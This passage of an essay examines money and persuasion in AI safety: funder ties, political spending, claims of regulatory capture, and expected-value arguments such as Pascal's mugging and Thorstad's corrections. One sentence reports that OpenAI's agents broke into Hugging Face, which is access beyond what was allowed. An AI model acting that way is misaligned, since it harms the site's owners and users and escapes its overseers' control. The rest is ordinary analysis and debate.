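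Staff at MIRI and at Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate ordinary work, have argued over which of them has more to gain from its opinions. American charities must disclose the pay of their senior people in tax filings, so outsiders can look up what MIRI's leaders earn, but they usually can't look up how much of a private startup its employees own. A charity's salaries rarely make anyone rich, whereas shares in a successful AI company can be worth a fortune, so the startup's staff have more to gain if all goes well. But most startups fail, and a dependable salary can matter more to someone's daily life than shares that may be worth nothing. Both groups therefore have a financial interest to declare, but comparing those interests can't show which group is right about AI.

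### Whether money changes what people say

The best-known complaint about the influence of money on the field came from two of its own researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. Their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk* argued that the study of human extinction relied on a "techno-utopian" outlook that few people share, and that a small group with unusual values should not decide which risks to take on everyone's behalf.

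When they released the paper, Cremer said that they had lost friends and collaborators over it and that some people had pressed them not to publish. Senior scholars had told them in private that criticising the movement's central figures could cost them and their institutions funding from effective altruists.

Some readers replied that a colleague who advises against publication may simply think the paper is weak. Others pointed to the movement's habit of inviting criticism, and the post did get a long and mostly serious discussion on the movement's forum. Outsiders can't determine what happened in the private conversations. But the account is evidence that people feared for their funding, and that fear is enough to silence some of them whether or not any funder would have punished them.

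Personal ties make such fears easier to understand. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) lists the grant among effective altruism's links to the industry. Open Philanthropy disclosed on its page about the grant that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who ran it. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic.

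Berger makes a smaller disclosure of the same kind in a footnote to his letter: his wife joined MATS, one of Coefficient's grantees, as a research manager in December 2025. To the funder's credit, critics know about the tie in both cases because the funder published it. Readers can then ask whether an outsider would have received the same grant, but they cannot tell from the disclosure alone.

Money can influence people without pushing them toward alarm. For years the field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, was calmer than the field's loudest advocates, and Yudkowsky was complaining about this when he criticised Cotra's forecast. Berger now writes that people who expected AGI soon have predicted progress much better than he did, and that he was at first sceptical that work on AI risk was as important as his colleagues thought. A researcher who wanted to please Open Philanthropy in 2020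 would have had some reason to sound less worried than Yudkowsky. Critics who say that funding led researchers to exaggerate need to show what the donors wanted to hear at the time.

Readers also need to distinguish funding that changed a person's views from funding that went to someone who already held them. One way is to compare what the person wrote before and after their first grant. If they had already predicted disaster for ten years while earning an unrelated salary, the grant didn't create the belief, but a prediction that first appeared a month after the money gives more reason for suspicion.

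Funders can change a public debate without changing anyone's mind, because they can choose whose opinions get an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take the risk from AI seriously, and that advocates have lately turned to social media. The campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the popular science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes a nonprofit close to the safety movement that is paying for coverage of AI.

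The funding argument is strongest when sources that seem independent share a funder. A reader who hears the same warning from a charity, a video and a news story may think that three people have looked into it independently. If one foundation paid for all three, they are weaker evidence than three independent sources, but they are still some evidence if the people who made them did their own work.

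The conclusion that the warnings deserve little weight follows only for readers who take somebody's word for the danger. Even then, as the discount calculation showed, a worthless warning is not evidence of safety. By contrast, other researchers can repeat a published experiment with AI systems, whoever paid for it.

### Money on the other side

Any rule for discounting speakers who have a financial interest must also apply to people who say that AI needs little regulation. Many of them invest in AI companies or build their products, and strict rules could cost them more than a safety researcher earns in a lifetime.

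Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in 2025 with more than $100 million. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the money came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and was meant to discourage politicians from regulating AI. By mid-October 2026 the group and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York. They had received no new donations in the latest quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million after OpenAI staff objected.

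Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on the 2026 elections, backing candidates of both parties. That is more than Leading the Future had spent, but Leading the Future is a single family of committees, so comparing its spending with a whole movement's doesn't show which side had more money overall.

Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He feared that politicians would keep quiet about AI if they expected a rich opponent to attack them. Leading the Future answered that any federal law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so people serious about safety should build a broad coalition. Both claims may be right, but each is also convenient for the speaker to believe.

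In September 2026 Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group critical of OpenAI, tried to find out who was behind the sudden attacks on AI safety advocates. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published by the newsletter Model Republic, he used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets. He identified dozens of accounts and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a doomer cult or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

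Johnston linked many of the accounts to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and other political groups close to the industry. He also found active critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismissed the fears as industry hype. He conceded that the safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too, but concluded that their accusers could equally be accused of running a paid campaign.

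Johnston's data show that people with a stake in AI were prominent in the backlash, but they are weaker evidence that anyone coordinated it. He searched for the attacks and then looked at who was making them, so he learned little about critics who worded their objections differently. One would also expect a burst of similar posts after a warning that millions of people had read, and journalists would have written about the warning in the same week without anyone telling them to.

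OpenAI made a similar inference about its critics. In 2025 it sent subpoenas to AI safety nonprofits, including Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company found it suspicious that several organisations had opposed its restructuring after Musk sued. But the restructuring was public, so its critics could all have objected at the same time without coordinating. To show that somebody was directing them, an investigator would need instructions, shared drafts or payments tied to particular statements.

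### Safety donors with shares in Anthropic

Some of the most important donors to AI safety have also invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, who has funded AI safety since the days of the Singularity Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz also invested. *Time* found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders, although Scribner notes that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, joined the company in 2025.

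Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. Berger projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that this depends on both companies completing their listings.

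Even charities whose work is far from AI have started to share a financial interest in it. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced a commitment that means the charity, which buys mosquito nets, may now benefit if those investments do well.

A donor with a fortune in Anthropic would lose a great deal if fear led a government to shut down frontier AI, which complicates the claim that donors are paying to frighten the public about AI. If such donors acted only out of financial interest, we would expect them to support safety research that makes AI products more trustworthy, speak gently about Anthropic, and avoid anything like a ban.

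Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism has grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. Sacks, by contrast, attacks the movement for holding the industry back. It would be hard for the same money to have bought both outcomes, though different recipients could have been paid for different purposes.

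Williams's objection is serious because money from AI increasingly funds outside scrutiny of AI companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the company brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Stan says independent scrutiny is becoming a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations. If the companies' shares collapsed, their inspectors' budgets could shrink too.

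Safety ratings of AI companies raise the same problem. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack essay, reports that Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which produces such ratings. Tallinn attends Anthropic's board meetings as an observer, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has commented on how the ratings work. According to the essay, SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest.

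The essay also mentions three downgrades, and accepts them as a sign that the ratings are not simply friendly. It argues that the arrangement is still wrong, as it would be if an early investor in a drug company funded the institute that tests the drug. I think both points hold. Someone deciding whether to trust this year's rating should give the downgrades a lot of weight, because a captive rater would have avoided them. But a government considering relying on such ratings for the next ten years should worry more about the arrangement, because it can't know which rating will matter most to the investors.

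### When the companies ask to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies backed slower or more deliberate development of the most advanced AI. Johnston names Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Their critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve it instead of the public.

Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses the companies of using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while they seek more influence over the rules. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) similarly argues that the movement's fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and putting it in fewer hands.

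Safety rules can protect the companies that ask for them. Suppose every developer has to spend $20 million a year on audits. That would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $20 billion in revenue, but all of it from a startup with $20 million. A limit on how fast anyone can train stronger models could also help the leading company, since it would make it harder for others to catch up.

So the companies have a motive, but their conduct doesn't fit a single plan very well. While Altman was endorsing the need for a slower pace, OpenAI's president was known as one of the largest donors to a group that opposed regulation. Over 1,000 employees of AI companies had backed pacing in July, and many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. Hashim and Irwin report that Public First, a political group backed by Anthropic, gave another $3 million to support Scott Wiener,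 a California politician and longtime advocate of AI safety. Anthropic may have supported him because it wants regulation to protect the public, because it could cope with regulation better than its rivals, or both.

AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares AI companies to cigarette makers, who hid the harm their product did. Yet the essay describes a secret agreement between chief executives as less likely than opportunism, in which they saw that talk of extinction was powerful and used it. Opportunism is easier to believe, because the Singularity Institute was warning about advanced AI years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The companies cannot have invented the fear, though they could still have found it useful.

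The text of a proposed rule is better evidence of regulatory capture than its supporters' motives. A rule that applies only to the largest developers is unlikely to be an attempt to destroy small ones. The suspicion is much stronger if the rule requires every company to hold a licence and the first licences go to the companies that drafted it. Two other useful tests are whether the regulator could refuse the company that lobbied for its creation, and whether outsiders could inspect that company's models without its permission.

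### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The funding argument became a government talking point in November 2025. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes how Sacks coined the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" for a network of effective altruist donors and the groups they support. Sacks claimed that their "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI, citing as evidence a poll in which 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States thought AI did more good than harm.

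A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied that the organisation supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concerns. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the network more fragmented and less sinister than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggested. He told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which were not the billionaires' main concern. He added that a risk is no less serious because some rich people worry about it.

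Sacks's poll does not show that donors changed American opinion, because China and the United States differ in their press, politics and economies as well as in how much effective altruists spend in each. He would need to show that American opinion shifted when and where donors spent money, and that other explanations, such as layoffs or bad experiences with chatbots, did not account for the change.

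Adelstein's reply is also out of date. By September 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, according to a *Politico* poll reported in Forlini (2026), *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. The public had come to share the donors' concern, but it had also heard warnings from the heads of the AI companies and from Coxon, so the poll doesn't show how much of the change was due to the donors' money.

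The administration widened its attack that month. President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using sanctimonious language to force the military into submission. Forlini describes the campaign as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it could lead to legislation, and reports that anti-AI sentiment seemed to grow during the campaign.

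The officials also had interests. Forlini notes that the administration feared losing ground to China and worried that a slowdown could sink a stock market that AI shares had lifted. Those fears may be reasonable, but they would also make it tempting to believe the danger was a hoax.

### Using a funding map

A map of who funds whom helps a reader with limited time decide which claims to check and what to check them for. In the same way, a tax office has good reason to audit a restaurant that takes mostly cash more often than a clerk on a fixed salary, but it still has to examine the books before it accuses the owner of anything.

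When a safety charity publishes a frightening experiment, the reader might ask how many set-ups the researchers tried before the AI misbehaved, and whether someone with a different funder got the same result. When a group that shares investors with Anthropic declares an Anthropic model safe, the reader might ask who chose the tests and whether the company could have stopped publication. The reader might also check the growth rate assumed in an industry group's estimate of what regulation would cost.

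A funding map also shows when people argue against their own financial interest. OpenAI's employees stood to gain financially from the company's success when they pushed its president to stop funding opponents of regulation. They might have been wrong about the policy, but a salary from a safety charity does not explain why they objected.

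## Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes in appeals to donors

Effective altruists usually compare donations by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If $5,000 spent on mosquito nets will almost certainly save one child, the donation's expected value is about one life. If the same $5,000 buys a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster that would kill ten million people, its expected value is ten lives. A donor who cares only about expected value should choose the second donation, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

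Insurers and road engineers routinely multiply the probability of a loss by its size, and few people object, because the size of those losses is fairly well known. The situation is different when a fundraiser can choose how large a disaster to describe. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving ten million people is worth a hundred-thousandth of a life, which nobody would pay $5,000 for. But if the stake is 10²⁰ lives, the same chance is worth a hundred million lives.

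### The size of the future

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an example of enormous stakes in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the huge group of galaxies that includes ours. He assumed it contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. If computers could run human minds, it could support about 10³⁸ lives per century.

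Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though every century of delay in developing technology wastes so many lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a tiny fraction of what extinction would. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The argument assumes, as a moral premise, that it is a great loss if happy people never come to exist, and many people reject this. Bostrom thought that those who count only people already alive should still care a great deal about extinction. He thought they would also have more reason to develop advanced technology quickly, because it might vastly extend those lives.

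Bostrom later estimated that the future could hold 10⁵² lives. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes the journalist Dylan Matthews, who noted that Bostrom assumed in his argument only a 1% chance that this estimate was right. That still leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives, so a gift that lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would be worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today.

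With a stake this large, a donor's doubts about a charity hardly matter. Even if its staff were a thousand times less likely to succeed than she had thought, her gift would, by this reasoning, still do more good than buying mosquito nets. The same reasoning could justify almost any other gift. A school lunch programme might feed a child who grows up to prevent a nuclear war, and nobody could show that the chance is below one in 10⁴⁰. Karnofsky had called this sort of argument non-contingent.

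### Eight lives for a dollar

Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, made the best-known attempt to estimate the value of its work. She gave the closing talk at the Institute's 2009 conference, the Singularity Summit. The talk was titled *How much it matters to know what matters*, according to a sceptical blogger who covered the conference live for The New Atlantis (2009).

*Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a LessWrong post inspired by the talk, lists her inputs:

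- an 80% chance that people eventually build AI, if nothing else destroys humanity first
- an 80% chance that AI without safeguards would kill us
- a 40% chance that people manage to create safeguards
- a 30% chance that current work makes the difference

The product of these inputs is a little over 7%, which was her estimate of the chance that current work would save the world. With about 7 billion people alive, that amounts to roughly 500 million expected lives. The New Atlantis blogger guessed that the 7% was the chance of the world ending, but the first two inputs alone would make that chance 64%.

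Salamon then divided the lives by the effort. A reader quoted a transcript of her words in the comments under an appeal for donations by the Singularity Institute (2011). She equated half a day of someone's time with "something like 800 lives", and $100 of funding with the same number, which is eight lives per dollar. If she spread the 500 million lives evenly over all the money the work would need, she must have assumed a total of about $60 million, or nearly a century of the Institute's income at the 2009 rate. GiveWell estimated that year that one of its favourite charities, VillageReach, would save a life for under $1,000, so Salamon's estimate implied thousands of times as many lives saved per dollar.

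She told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications, and to recalculate more carefully if the stakes looked high. But she also said the bargain seemed robust, and that it might be about ten times smaller if AI developed slowly. Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* describes the talk as about how long to spend thinking about what to think about. According to The New Atlantis, she ended by calling for donations to AI research and the Institute.

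In 2013 XiXiDu attributed to Salamon the claim that each dollar donated to MIRI saved eight lives. Her defenders objected, correctly, that she had estimated the value of a whole field of work rather than of one charity, though she had recommended that charity at the end of her talk. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, said the estimate was nowhere near as robust as she had claimed. Salamon agreed, adding that the issue now seemed more complicated to her and that her estimate of what a donation achieved was lower, though still high.

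The estimate seemed robust because even if each of the four probabilities were halved, the result would fall sixteenfold, to one life for every two dollars, and the research would still look far better than any malaria charity. Most of the result comes from multiplying by 7 billion, a figure nobody disputed. One reader of the LessWrong post complained that statements like "Probability that AI will kill us = 80%" had no content at all.

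Mistakes are hard to notice in calculations like this because the right and wrong answers can look equally implausible. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, another LessWrong post, assumed a 10% risk from AI and supposed that a hundred good papers, at $100,000 each, would persuade 30% of researchers to take safety seriously. It concluded that a dollar saved a little over two lives, but the correct result from its figures is 21. Its author was "instantly suspicious" of so large a result but did not notice that it was ten times too small.

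The estimate can also have the wrong sign, because a donation might do harm. The person who listed Salamon's inputs thought that AI might turn out either clean and mathematical or messy and experimental. If it was messy, funding the Institute's clean approach could do slight harm by drawing attention away from the kind of safety work that was needed. With billions of lives at stake, even a tiny chance of making things worse means a large expected harm.

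### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky himself named the most extreme form of this reasoning in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). The name refers to Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that people should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill a number of people too large to write out in digits. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the victim sees any real chance that he is not, the expected number of deaths is still enormous. If the victim becomes more doubtful, the stranger can name a larger number.

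Threatening a larger number of deaths takes hardly any longer, and Yudkowsky could not find a good formal reason why the threat should become improbable as fast as that number grows. He was sure that he would not hand over the money, and he thought it more likely that his understanding of rationality was flawed than that rationality required him to pay.

Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to use magic to repay him. The mugger asks how unlikely Pascal thinks this is, then promises a reward large enough to outweigh those odds. Pascal finds no mistake in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

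A Pascal's mugging is an argument that a tiny chance of an enormous payoff should outweigh every ordinary consideration. In August 2010, under GiveWell's post on the Singularity Summit, Karnofsky and the philosopher Nick Beckstead discussed whether appeals to prevent extinction were muggings. Beckstead pointed out that a swing-state voter has roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody thinks such voters are being mugged. He thought that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which would save an expected 70 million of the people then alive, mattered more than an election. A one-in-ten-million chance of doing that lowers the risk by one in a billion. He believed a lifetime of well-chosen donations could achieve as much, while Salamon's estimate implied that a single dollar could.

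Beckstead admitted that the comparison with voting was imperfect, because millions of other people vote and very few were working to prevent extinction. Karnofsky replied that low probabilities alone did not bother him. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the numbers. He used the term "Pascal's mugging" for cases where he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low, and could not think precisely enough to choose a figure low enough to justify refusing.

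Beckstead suggested that a person can be sure a probability is above some minimum without knowing the probability itself. For example, he had no idea how likely the copper market was to do very well in 30 years, but he put the odds at no less than one in a thousand. Karnofsky answered that he could not comfortably set any minimum for the Institute's chance of success. He acknowledged that anyone who felt confident the chance was above 0.01% should reach a different conclusion.

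### Karnofsky's adjustment for error

A year later, in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011), Karnofsky expressed his discomfort as a formula. He complained that a donor who follows the highest estimate treats a guess and a careful measurement alike. If every donor did this, charities would have little reason to collect evidence. He compared the problem to choosing a restaurant by its online ratings, where a perfect score from a few diners is less impressive than a slightly lower score from many.

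The formula assumes that the donor's prior for the true value of a gift is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of s². Someone then estimates that a particular gift is worth X, with an error variance of e². The donor should average the prior mean and the estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise (the weights are 1/s² and 1/e²). Because the prior mean is zero, the adjusted value is X·s²/(s² + e²).

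| Claimed value (X) | Typical error (e) | Adjusted value when s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0.001 |

When the error in an estimate is as large as the estimate itself, an estimate of 1,000 is worth a hundredth as much as an estimate of 10, because extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution. The chance of a gift lying a thousand standard deviations above the mean is one in a number with more than 200,000 digits, so error is always the better explanation for a rough estimate of 1,000.

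The adjustment also gives donors a reason to investigate large claims rather than dismiss them. If research reduced the error of the last claim from 1,000 to 10 and the estimate stayed at 1,000, its adjusted value would rise from 0.001 to about 10. Such research is hard to do for extinction because nobody can count the extinctions a charity has prevented in the way that a doctor can count patients' heart attacks and change the treatment if there are too many.

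Critics objected to Karnofsky's use of a bell curve for the prior. If the prior has fatter tails, meaning that extremely good gifts are rare but not absurdly so, a donor should discount large claims much less. Suppose that of 100,000 charities, ten are actually worth 1,000 and the rest are worth about nothing. All ten claim to be worth 1,000, and so do 1% of the others. A donor who picks at random from the roughly 1,010 charities making the claim can expect a value of about 10, compared with 0.001 under Karnofsky's assumptions.

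Some people apply the bell curve to the number of zeros in a gift's value, so the formula adjusts the zeros instead of the value itself. If the prior and the estimate each have a typical spread of one zero, a claim that a gift is 1,000 times better than usual shrinks to about 30 times better, which may still be enough reason to choose it.

There is some evidence for fat tails. The philosopher Toby Ord found in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013) that the best of a long list of health programmes appeared to do about 15,000 times as much good per dollar as the worst. Eradicating smallpox cost around $300 million and has saved tens of millions of lives. But some of the spread in Ord's data must come from error. In 2011, GiveWell found that calculation errors had made one of the most impressive estimates, for treating children with intestinal worms, about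 a hundred times too favourable.

Readers of LessWrong had a similar argument about Salamon's figure. One thought that a claim of eight lives per dollar needed a lot of evidence to overcome its low prior, and that believing sketchy arguments with extreme conclusions was a bad strategy in general. Another said his prior didn't rule out such a claim, because he could imagine many possible worlds in which small efforts had huge effects. Karnofsky's formula can't settle this disagreement because the prior is one of its inputs. But it does show that accepting a rough and enormous estimate at face value means making a strong assumption about how common enormous successes are.

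### When the odds are not tiny

When a LessWrong reader wrote in 2012 that the Institute had made an extraordinary claim and needed extraordinary evidence, Yudkowsky replied that large consequences do not make a claim improbable. Global warming, for example, would have very large consequences, but standard physics predicts that carbon dioxide will trap heat. He suggested asking which well-supported belief would have to be false for the claim to be true, and he could not think of one that an AI ending the world would contradict.

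The reader answered that he had a different reason for calling the claim extraordinary. The claim was that the Institute was better than any other charity at turning money into protection from extinction, and most charities are not the best at anything. Yudkowsky's point is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't raise the prior probability that a particular organisation is the best at reducing it.

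In 2013 he went further and declared that he would "abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk, the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He argued that humanity faced several powerful new technologies, so if one project had only a tiny chance of affecting the outcome, another should have a larger chance. He accepted that a single dollar could make only a very small difference to a large project. In his view, the case for a project is Pascalian only if the whole project has a tiny chance of success and its supporters use the size of the stakes to end the discussion.

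Salamon's estimate was not a Pascal's mugging by that test. She gave current work about a 7% chance of saving the world, and the chance per dollar was tiny only because the work would need a lot of money. It might still have been a mugging by Karnofsky's test, since he cared about how well anyone could support the 7% figure.

Supporters did not always follow Yudkowsky's rule. In August 2015 Matthews attended an effective altruism conference at Google's offices in California and reported for Vox that the movement was turning from global poverty toward research on AI. He had heard people defend this shift by citing Bostrom's 10⁵² lives. He wrote that giving $1,000 to MIRI might lower the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷ and save 10³⁵ expected lives, or it might lower the risk by 10⁻⁶⁵ and save a ten-trillionth of a life. He did not believe that anyone understood the risk well enough to distinguish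 between the two possibilities.

Scott Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex that people who worry about AI didn't depend on this argument or use it very often. He also thought Matthews was far too casual about assigning tiny probabilities. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁵ is about as likely as picking one particular atom at random from a hundred million Suns, and few people know anything about the future with that much confidence. Alexander was right about that, but being unable to defend 10⁻⁶⁵ doesn't give a donor evidence for 10⁻¹⁷. Karnofsky had described this problem in 2010.

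The Institute's own 2011 appeal offered to match donations up to $125,000, listed recent achievements and quoted Peter Thiel, who called the charity "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy". It did not mention tiny odds or galaxies. Readers discussed the eight lives in the comments. One said that he would give his money to the Institute if the figure was true, while another thought that any rough calculation with such a result was probably wrong.

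Such calculations continue, though few now start from a tiny risk. Readers of *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, compared estimates of the work needed to save one life, which included a year and five minutes. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, the second estimate implies saving 24,000 times as many lives with the same amount of work.

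### Thorstad's corrections

In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2023), David Thorstad argued that published estimates of the stakes greatly exaggerate the value of preventing extinction, even if every future life counts as much as a present one.

Thorstad criticized Bostrom's claim that, on cautious assumptions, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. He pointed out that this calculation uses the total risk over the whole future. Humanity would have to survive for about a billion years, or ten million centuries, to get the full benefit. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, it would need to keep the risk of extinction to about two in a million per century on average. Ord, who is among those most worried about such disasters, put the risk for the present century alone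 at one in six.

High risk in later centuries makes it less valuable to survive this one. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last five centuries, counting this one. Removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it from 80% to 100%, so the expected gain is a fifth of five centuries, or one century. If the risk is 1% in every century, humanity can expect a hundred centuries, but removing this century's risk raises the chance of survival by only one percentage point, so the gain is again one century. Whatever the constant risk, removing it for one century is worth a century of human life, which is an enormous benefit but far less than 10⁵² lives.

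Thorstad also objected that these estimates often assume a population as large as the available resources could support. People in rich countries already have fewer children than they could afford, and they may continue to.

The usual reply is that we live in an unusually dangerous period, and that if humanity gets through it, the risk may fall and stay low. Suppose the risk fell to one in 10,000 per century after this one. Survivors could then expect about 10,000 more centuries, so removing a 20% risk now would be worth roughly 2,000 centuries instead of one. People who work on AI have a particular reason to expect such a fall, because a powerful AI with good goals might protect humanity from other dangers. A reader commenting on Salamon's calculation in the LessWrong thread remarked that successful AI would solve every other existential risk. Thorstad wants evidence that the risk would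 fall so far and stay low for so long. A donor who relies on this reply has to believe that the risk is high now and that it will later stay very low for a very long time.

Some supporters have included a version of his correction in their own calculations. A calculator on the Effective Altruism Forum assumes a 2% risk in every future generation, 3.3 billion births per generation and a 50% chance that a catastrophe caused by AI would be permanent. It calculates that about 90 billion people are at stake, which is over ten times the number now alive but a tiny fraction of Bostrom's figure.

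If the risk from AI is anywhere near as high as many researchers now say, the case for donating doesn't depend on counting future generations. The economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of national output a year to prevent it. Jones adds that this depends on how effective the spending is. Spending that removed only a tenth of the 1% risk would be worth $10,000 per person, or $500 a year for twenty years.

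## Fear, vivid stories and confident language as means of persuasion

Few donors calculate expected values themselves. Most read an appeal, a news story or a book, and the author's words, examples and tone affect how convincing they find the argument. Persuasive framing is the way someone presents a claim to move an audience, as opposed to the evidence for it. All writing involves some framing, so finding it in a text proves little. A more useful test is whether the same method would work as well for a false claim.

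A burglar alarm salesman can describe a break-in so vividly that a listener goes home and checks her windows. His story works equally well whether her street had ten burglaries last year or none. Police figures for the street would frighten her only if burglary were common there, unless he selected the worst years.

Scott Alexander's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017) gave the usual names to two kinds of weapon in a dispute. A symmetric weapon works equally well for both sides, while an asymmetric weapon works better for the side that is right. Alexander counted violence, rhetoric and documentaries as symmetric. A health institute can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to research the company paid for. If both hire good film-makers, viewers learn nothing about cigarettes. Logical debate is asymmetric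 because, done properly, it can prove only true things. Alexander did not want anyone to give up rhetoric while their opponents used it, but he thought people who rely on it can win only "by coincidence".

In practice the distinction is less clear. Alexander's claim about debate assumed that everyone involved is intelligent, charitable and wise, and he admitted that this may never happen. Tobacco companies also sponsored accurate research into other causes of disease, so even facts can be a symmetric weapon when someone chooses which ones to present. In a later essay, available as a recording on Play Podcasts, he asked whether reasoned debate might sometimes favour the wrong side, such as by talking people out of customs that work for reasons nobody can explain. Emotion can also be accurate. Someone who feels nothing on hearing that her house is on fire has misunderstood the news, and a vivid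 description might correct her mistake.

### Claims that drive listeners away

In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, multifoliaterose, then a graduate student in pure mathematics, argued that the Singularity Institute was both bad at persuasion and careless about it. When listeners find a claim incredible, they come to dislike the speaker's other claims and cause, especially if the speaker seems to be seeking status. Other people then stay away from the subject so that they won't be associated with it, and all of this can happen even if the speaker is right.

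The main example was Yudkowsky's remark that if a meteorite hit him, one colleague would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety" and another would have the job of recognising a new Yudkowsky if one appeared. Most of the clever people multifoliaterose knew who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible, and seemed less willing to think about extinction than before. The post concluded that donating to the Institute probably increased the danger, and that donors should withhold their money until the staff became more careful.

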